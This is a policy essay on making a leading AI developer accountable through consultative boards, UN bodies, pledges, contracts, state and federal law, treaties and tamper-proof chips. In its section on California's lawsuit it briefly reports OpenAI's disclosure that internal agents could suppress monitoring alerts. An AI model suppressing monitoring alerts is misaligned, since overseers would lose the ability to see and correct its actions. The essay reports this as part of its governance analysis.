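The Board had less influence when the stakes were higher. In 2022 Facebook asked for its advice on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request weeks later. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* criticised the reversal. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration. Three months later, in April, the Board called the changes hasty and issued 17 recommendations, as The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over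 policy overhaul* (2025) reported.

Meta also controls much of the information the Board needs. The Board complained about this in its first annual report and still writes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Access has improved somewhat. *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes how the Board has used the Meta Content Library, a research database Meta gave it access to, to measure the effects of its own recommendations.

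The Oversight Board now wants to do similar work for AI companies. In July 2026 it published an assessment of whether leading AI models restrict political speech, and in October it addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Working for other companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, which Meta had not moved ahead with by May. An AI leader that founds such a board should therefore give it the right to work for other companies from the start.

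### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

Governments without a frontier developer can also be heard through the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel produces a yearly report that summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue brings governments and other interested groups together to discuss these topics. Meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

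Neither body has any authority over developers, so neither can require a company to share test results, answer a finding or delay a release. The panel works from existing research, so its report would miss a leading developer's most worrying results if the company kept them private. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so Washington is less likely to press the leading American companies to cooperate.

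Any influence on developers has to be indirect. A small country's regulator could cite the panel instead of relying on the leader's own account of its model, and several regulators that read the same report might make the same demand. Such effects would be hard to trace, because developers have no duty to reply and nobody has to keep a record like the Oversight Board's. The Dialogue could fix part of this with little effort by inviting each frontier developer to answer the panel's main findings in writing, then publishing the answers and the names of those that did not respond.

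### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that consultation makes a company look accountable while leaving its power intact. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms but, as the title indicates, considers its larger promise of legitimacy empty. Ben Wyskida, spokesman for a rival group of critics, told Fast Company that the Board's members should all resign because Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" them (*What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?*, 2025).

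Defenders reply that publishing advice makes it more expensive for a company to ignore. Suppose ignoring a public recommendation would cost the leader $4 million in lost customers and political goodwill. The leader would accept a change that cost $3 million and refuse one that cost $10 million. If the advice were private, it might refuse both. On this account, consultation can secure small changes but not big ones, which is roughly what happened at Meta.

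Meta's record cannot prove this, because the company might have made some of the changes anyway, and a high acceptance rate could simply mean that the Board avoids recommending what it expects Meta to refuse. The reply is also weaker when one developer leads, because customers then find it harder to leave, and the $4 million might shrink to $1 million.

A consultative body would be harder to ignore if it could delay a decision until the leader had given it the relevant information and answered its objections in writing. The leader could still go ahead afterwards, so the body would not have a veto. The body would have to submit its objections within, say, two weeks so that it could not stall a release, and the leader could launch as soon as it had answered them.

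## Making the leader's commitments binding

A leader can promise to admit evaluators, share test results, accept a vote or answer its critics before a launch, and then break any of these promises. A commitment is credible when others can rely on it because breaking it would harm the leader, be visible to others or be impossible. Such commitments are harder to obtain from a developer that is already far ahead.

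### Why promises weaken as the lead grows

A developer that considers only its own interests will keep a promise if it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. If *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost when others find out, and *p* is the chance that they do, it keeps the promise when

*p* × *C* > *G*

Suppose a developer has promised not to suppress evaluators' findings. Hiding one bad finding would protect $50 million of sales, but there is a 50% chance that outsiders would discover this and customers would take $200 million of business to rivals. The expected cost is $100 million, so the developer keeps its promise. Two years later it is far ahead and sells much more, so hiding a similar finding would protect $150 million. Customers now have nowhere else to go, so discovery would cost only $60 million. The expected cost is then $30 million, and the developer gains by breaking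 its promise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that the country's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do once others could no longer constrain it. A penalty that looks large today might also look trivial after AI had made the country much richer.

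They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change because new people take over or the same people become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Companies have this problem too. If there is a 10% chance each year that new managers will drop a promise, the promise has only a 59% chance of lasting five years, however sincere the present managers are.

Setting the penalty as a share of the leader's revenue helps with the first problem, because the penalty grows as the revenue does. Solving the second requires terms that the leader's future managers cannot change on their own.

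### Six ways to bind a leader

The table ranks the main options from weakest to strongest by how hard it is for the leader to escape without anyone else's consent.

| Means | What happens if the leader breaks the promise | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public pledge | Criticism, perhaps lost customers | Rewrite the pledge |
| 2. Contract | The other party can sue | Pay damages, or let the contract expire |
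| 3. Company charter | Directors or trustees can remove the managers | Persuade shareholders to change the charter |
| 4. Domestic law | Fines and court orders | Lobby for repeal, or move the work abroad |
| 5. Treaty | Other states can retaliate | Withdraw after giving notice |
| 6. Technical means | The forbidden action fails | Find a flaw, or build a newer system outside the scheme |

The strongest ways to make the leader's commitments binding take the longest to arrange. A company can publish a pledge in an afternoon, but the most ambitious technical methods do not exist yet.

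Contracts and charters are similar in strength. A charter binds future managers, but outsiders usually cannot enforce it. A contract gives the other party a right to sue, though normally only for its own loss. If the leader shuts out an evaluator, the evaluator might lose a few weeks' fees, far less than the public loses. The contract should therefore name other beneficiaries who can enforce it, such as partner governments.

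Whether domestic law or a treaty should come first depends on whether the leader is a private company or a government. Domestic law with daily fines may restrain a private company better than a treaty without inspectors. But a government that runs the leading project can exempt it from domestic law, so other countries would need a treaty.

Regulators can also turn a company's promises into an agreement that it cannot change alone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. It requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The review is compulsory but not independent, because the committee is part of OpenAI.

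### The record of public pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as red teaming, information sharing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies that eventually signed had done to meet them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored a point when documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what an indicator described.

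OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the first six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

These scores measure published evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, since the company might have done the same work anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that companies report their progress,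 perhaps six months after signing.

A company can also withdraw a pledge. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

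Anthropic's change makes some sense while several companies are close together, since a lone pause may let a less careful rival take the lead. It also still allows a pause by a company that is clearly ahead, which would give up the least by pausing. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether its lead was significant. The weaker parties could instead ask for a fixed test, such as a six-month gap on a public index, and for an outside body to apply it.

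A developer can deliver less than it promised when the promise has no agreed definition, as happened with OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November gave them less. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR.

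OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described. Later phases could still provide that access, but without a deadline, OpenAI can delay it indefinitely without breaking the commitment.

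### The White House Accord

A company that has made two promises can cite the one that is easier to keep. OpenAI said the November agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's separate pledge.

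President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The Accord is more than a private pledge, because six companies made it together and a president can embarrass any that ignores it. But a president may have reasons not to criticise a leading company whose technology his government uses, and the next president may care less about the Accord. The 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. Weaker parties could make the Accord more useful by asking each signatory to name its auditor, publish the auditor's terms and give a date for the first report.

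### California's case against OpenAI

A company can face legal consequences if its public statements mislead people. On 16 November 2026, the same day OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its testing of powerful models. He calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

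Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes would include better monitoring and secure test environments, and the state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

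OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and says it will keep working with Bonta's office. No court has decided whether the allegations are true or whether the alleged conduct broke the law.

Any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. It would total $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents were one violation, and $2.5 billion if a million misled customers each counted as one. A court order might matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not rewrite it the way it can rewrite a policy.

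The suit could also make companies less open. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide to publish less. A legal duty to report such incidents, with a heavier penalty for hiding one than for having one, would weaken the incentive to withhold them.

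### What the law requires on outside assessment

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice also promise to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, which the Act itself does not require. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A leader could use the second exception by setting qualifications that hardly anyone meets.

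Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. A promise in the framework is therefore enforceable until the company removes it, which it can do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but not to hire an outside auditor. Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315.

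| Rule | Outside assessment | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission can order it, and signatories promise it for the riskiest models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
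| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Bill | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | None |

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern those who assess AI. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules. SB 813, in its original form, would let state-approved private bodies certify models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a leader to give evaluators access. The legal protection in SB 813 is an incentive to seek certification, but it matters less to a leader that does not expect to lose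 such a lawsuit.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would go much further on outside assessment than the state laws above. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its requirements depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer is "large" if, over 36 months, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to undergo a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, and publish the report with redactions. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

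The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Weighing risk against benefits is a loose standard for a leader, because its model may promise enormous benefits. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about how many future medical discoveries would justify a 1% chance of disaster.

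A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then order restrictions on the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

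For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the ordinary fine of $1 million a day is about 7% of daily revenue. If its revenue grew to $50 billion, the same fine would be 0.7%. This is an example of the power shift problem, which the EU's percentage fine avoids. The bill's rules for large developers also might not cover a state-backed leader, because a government project that sold nothing would fall below the revenue thresholds.

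LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. The original version would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

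Politico reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Since unfinished bills expire with each Congress, Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. An industry representative expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

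State laws have opponents in Washington too. The Utah lawmaker, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state's senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed", and that the bill died in the senate after clearing a house committee without dissent. An executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the opposing view that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Weaker parties that rely on domestic law should therefore also secure a contract, in case the law changes or never passes.

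### How a leading state could reassure others

A law that binds American companies does little to reassure a country that fears the American government. Patell and Guest worry that an adversary might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. It might attack even if private companies owned the most powerful systems, because it may believe the government controls those companies or could take them over. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

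The first method in *Demonstrating Restraint* is costly signalling, in which a state accepts disadvantages that show its intentions or change its incentives. One form is tying hands, in which a state arranges to lose more if it later breaks a promise. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation.

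The threat of punishment for breaking a promise works poorly when the leader has a great deal to gain. A government that planned to dominate others could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. American voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments can punish it only if they still have the power to do so. The punishment would therefore have to outweigh what even an aggressive government expected to gain.

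The second method is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action difficult or impossible. It deals with both problems because it does not depend on future leaders' incentives or intentions. The strongest versions need technology that does not exist. Steps a government could take sooner include diplomacy, writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern its models' behaviour, and changing its own rules on using AI and going to war.

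Patell and Guest think partial reassurance might be enough, because adversaries are uncertain about several things. Suppose an adversary believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the adversary. These multiply to a 10% chance of disaster. If the adversary would attack at anything above 8%, reassurance that halves only the last figure lowers the total to 5% and prevents the war. The promise also doesn't have to last forever if the adversary expects to catch up.

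Some Americans would call this an unnecessary concession. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit too, since a war with a nearly equal power would do it terrible harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. The reply is persuasive if the risk of such a war is substantial, but if the risk is tiny, a government may prefer not to bind itself.

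### Access that the supplier cannot revoke

One form of foreclosure would give another state a working copy of the leader's model on terms that the leader could not later change. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in one evening, so a foreign government has good reason to want this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how special chips might make it possible:

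- The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which checks everything that goes in or out.
- The leader encrypts its model so that only particular sealed devices, in the other state's data centre, can unlock it.
- The other state sends questions and receives answers, which the leader cannot read.
- The device refuses to export the weights or remove the safeguards. If somebody tries to open the case, it erases its secret keys.

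The other state would get private black-box access that nobody could withdraw, and the leader would know that its model could not be copied or altered. The same chips could enforce rules on the leader, for example by blocking a very large training run unless several states approve it.

But the chips might have to install a software update every three months or stop working. These updates would fix security flaws, but whoever controlled the updates could use them to cut off access. To prevent this, the chips would need either a permanent rule allowing the agreed use or updates that take effect only when a group of states approves them.

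Permanent access to the model the leader delivered would lose value as better models appear, and the leader may have a much better one within a year, so the agreement should include a schedule for delivering new versions. Permanent access would also make it hard for the leader to withdraw a model that turned out to have a dangerous fault. A fair exception might let the leader and one independent state together suspend a model for a few days. Because the access is black-box, it would help a government more with defence than with checking how the model works inside.

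Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but several technical problems remain. The case would have to resist attack by a determined state, and all sides would need to trust the factories that made it. Large models need to run across several chips, and in April 2025 existing secure processors could not protect a workload spread that way. Early versions might have to compromise on security. For now, another state has to rely on contracts and treaties for access to the leader's best model.

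### A sample commitment and how to evade it

The following clause could go into a contract, a settlement with a regulator or a statute:

Within seven days of first using a new model for its own work, the developer will give access to the model and its training records to an evaluator chosen by an independent fund. The evaluator will publish its report within 45 days of that first use. The developer will not release the model until the evaluator has published the report. For each day it withholds access or releases the model early, the developer will forfeit one day's average revenue, taken from a deposit held by an outside trustee.

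The penalty would be about $14 million a day for a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue and about $137 million a day for one with $50 billion, so it would grow with the developer's lead. The developer could still find ways to evade each part.

| Part | Wording | How the leader could evade it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First internal use of a new model | Call the model an update, or its use a test | List every model in use, and let the evaluator decide which are new |
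| Verifier | An evaluator chosen by an independent fund | Offer its best staff jobs, or bury it in irrelevant files | A waiting period before staff change sides, and a right to search the records |
| Deadline | Seven days for access, 45 for the report | Leave out crucial records and let the 45 days run out | The ban on release continues until the evaluator confirms that it has what it asked for |
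| Penalty | One day's revenue per day, from a deposit | Treat the penalty as a business expense, or carry on after the deposit is empty | A larger daily sum after the first week, and a court order to stop if the deposit runs out |

The revised deadline lets the evaluator delay a release indefinitely by asking for more records. A second person, named in advance, should decide within three days whether a request is reasonable.

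The penalty also works better in a statute than in a contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that sets a payment to punish a breach rather than to estimate the loss, and a payment of a day's revenue might look like punishment. The parties could strengthen a contract by explaining in it how they estimated the harm an untested model might do.

A leader could avoid all four parts by changing the commitment itself, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, so the clause needs a rule for amendments. For example, the leader might have to give a year's notice and get the fund's consent, and no change could apply to a model already in training.
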